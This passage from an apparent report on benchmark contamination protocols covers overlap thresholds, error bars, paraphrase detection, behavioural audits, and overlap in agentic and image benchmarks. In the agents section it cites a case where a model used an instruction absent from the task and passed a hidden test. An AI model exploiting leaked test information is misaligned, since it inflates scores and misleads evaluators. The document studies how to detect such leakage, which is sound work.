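A rival model with overlap reported only at the 80% threshold would seem to have far less overlap than Heron 2, even if its data were the same. The gain in score hardly depends on the threshold here, so a reader can be fairly confident that the overlap a text search can detect added one or two points.

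The error bars on the gain are much smaller than those on the scores because the full test and the clean subset share most of their items. At the 20% threshold, Heron 2 answered 85% of the 120 flagged items and 72.5% of the other 880. The standard error of the gain is

0.12 × √(0.85 × 0.15/120 + 0.725 × 0.275/880) = 0.0043,

or 0.43 points, which gives a 95% margin of 0.8. A reader who had only the two scores and their margins would wrongly conclude that a gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. For comparisons between two models, Mehta and Chen resample the tasks 10,000 times and recompute the difference each time, which item results would allow anyone to do.

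The item file needs both the longest match and the token share because the longest match alone can miss edited copies, as the planted copies show. If someone changes every tenth token in a 100-token item, the longest matching run is nine tokens, or 9% of the item, which is below the 20% threshold. The token share would be 90%.

### Could developers optimise for the published rule?

A developer can defeat a fixed rule without being dishonest. If it filters its training data with the baseline search and then measures overlap with the same search, it will find close to zero overlap, even if many reworded copies remain.

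Developers should therefore report the baseline result before and after filtering. For filtered data, the semantic search and the planted paraphrases give the more informative results. After the developer has committed to a fixed copy of its data, an auditor could also choose part of the search at random, such as the language to translate the test questions into.

Testing a model's behaviour offers some protection against deliberate evasion, but only when the advantage gained is large. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's results on public and fresh questions, and estimates how often the audit would detect an advantage of a given size. In one simulated case, it detected a 5-point advantage 2.6% of the time and a 10-point advantage 96.8% of the time. With 300 control questions instead of 900, the detection rate for the 10-point advantage fell to 69%.

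### What happens when the settings age?

Better search methods will appear, and a protocol can adopt them the way other technical standards adopt changes, with numbered versions and a period in which developers report results under both the old and new versions. If developers saved the position and length of every match, they could calculate new scores after many protocol changes without searching the corpus again.

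The model used as the judge in the semantic search will become outdated sooner. If a company withdraws it, nobody can repeat the result. An open-weight judge with a fixed prompt would avoid this problem, though a newer closed model might be somewhat more accurate.

### Can small developers afford it?

Very small teams can run the text search. The *MeditronFO* team adapted the Apertus project's eight-token search, and its software logs every removed text with the benchmark item it matched. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes both a text search and a search by meaning for the post-training data of a small cybersecurity model. Xin, an independent researcher, checked 1.67 million problems.

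Human review takes more work. If each of Xin's 594 pairs took a minute to review, the first round alone would have taken each reviewer about ten hours. A protocol could have small developers review a random sample of perhaps 50 matches and report the error rate.

Many small developers also start from another company's model and can't search the data it was trained on. They should name that model and link to its overlap report or, if there isn't one, state that most of the training data was not searched. That would put some pressure on the larger company to publish a report, since its customers would all be disclosing that its data was not searched.

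### Agents and images

Agentic benchmarks need a different unit of comparison, because a task consists of a description, files, tools and hidden tests. Ivison and colleagues compared only the descriptions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, while working on a task, cited an instruction that was not in the task, used it to choose a formula, and got a value that the hidden test accepted. If the instruction came from training data, searching that data for the task description might never have found it.

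Surge AI used a simpler rule for its programming data, discarding every training task from any code repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE. This rule removes more than necessary, but it is easy to state and check, and it doesn't depend on how a task is worded. It would be impractical for pretraining, where developers want the code from popular repositories. A report on pretraining data could instead give three separate figures for the share of benchmark tasks whose repository, reference repair or hidden tests appear in the data.

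For images, developers can compare perceptual hashes, but these produce many false alarms. *OmniVCBench* compared 4,428 test images with about 328,000 training images. A single hash flagged 22,768 pairs as matches, a stricter check left 45, and manual review confirmed none. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan benchmarks, found that a standard hash wrongly flagged 93% of a collection known to be clean, probably because brain scans look so alike. An image protocol would need to make developers report both the false-alarm rate on a collection known to be clean and the miss rate on planted copies.

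Two images can also overlap without looking alike. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) counts overlap in tissue images by patient and by the institution that supplied the sample. Overlap by institution was consistently higher, even for some datasets whose developers seemed to have separated the patients. A model can learn the characteristics of one hospital's images and do well on test images from the same hospital. For these benchmarks, the protocol would have to require both counts, since a search for duplicate images would find neither kind of overlap.
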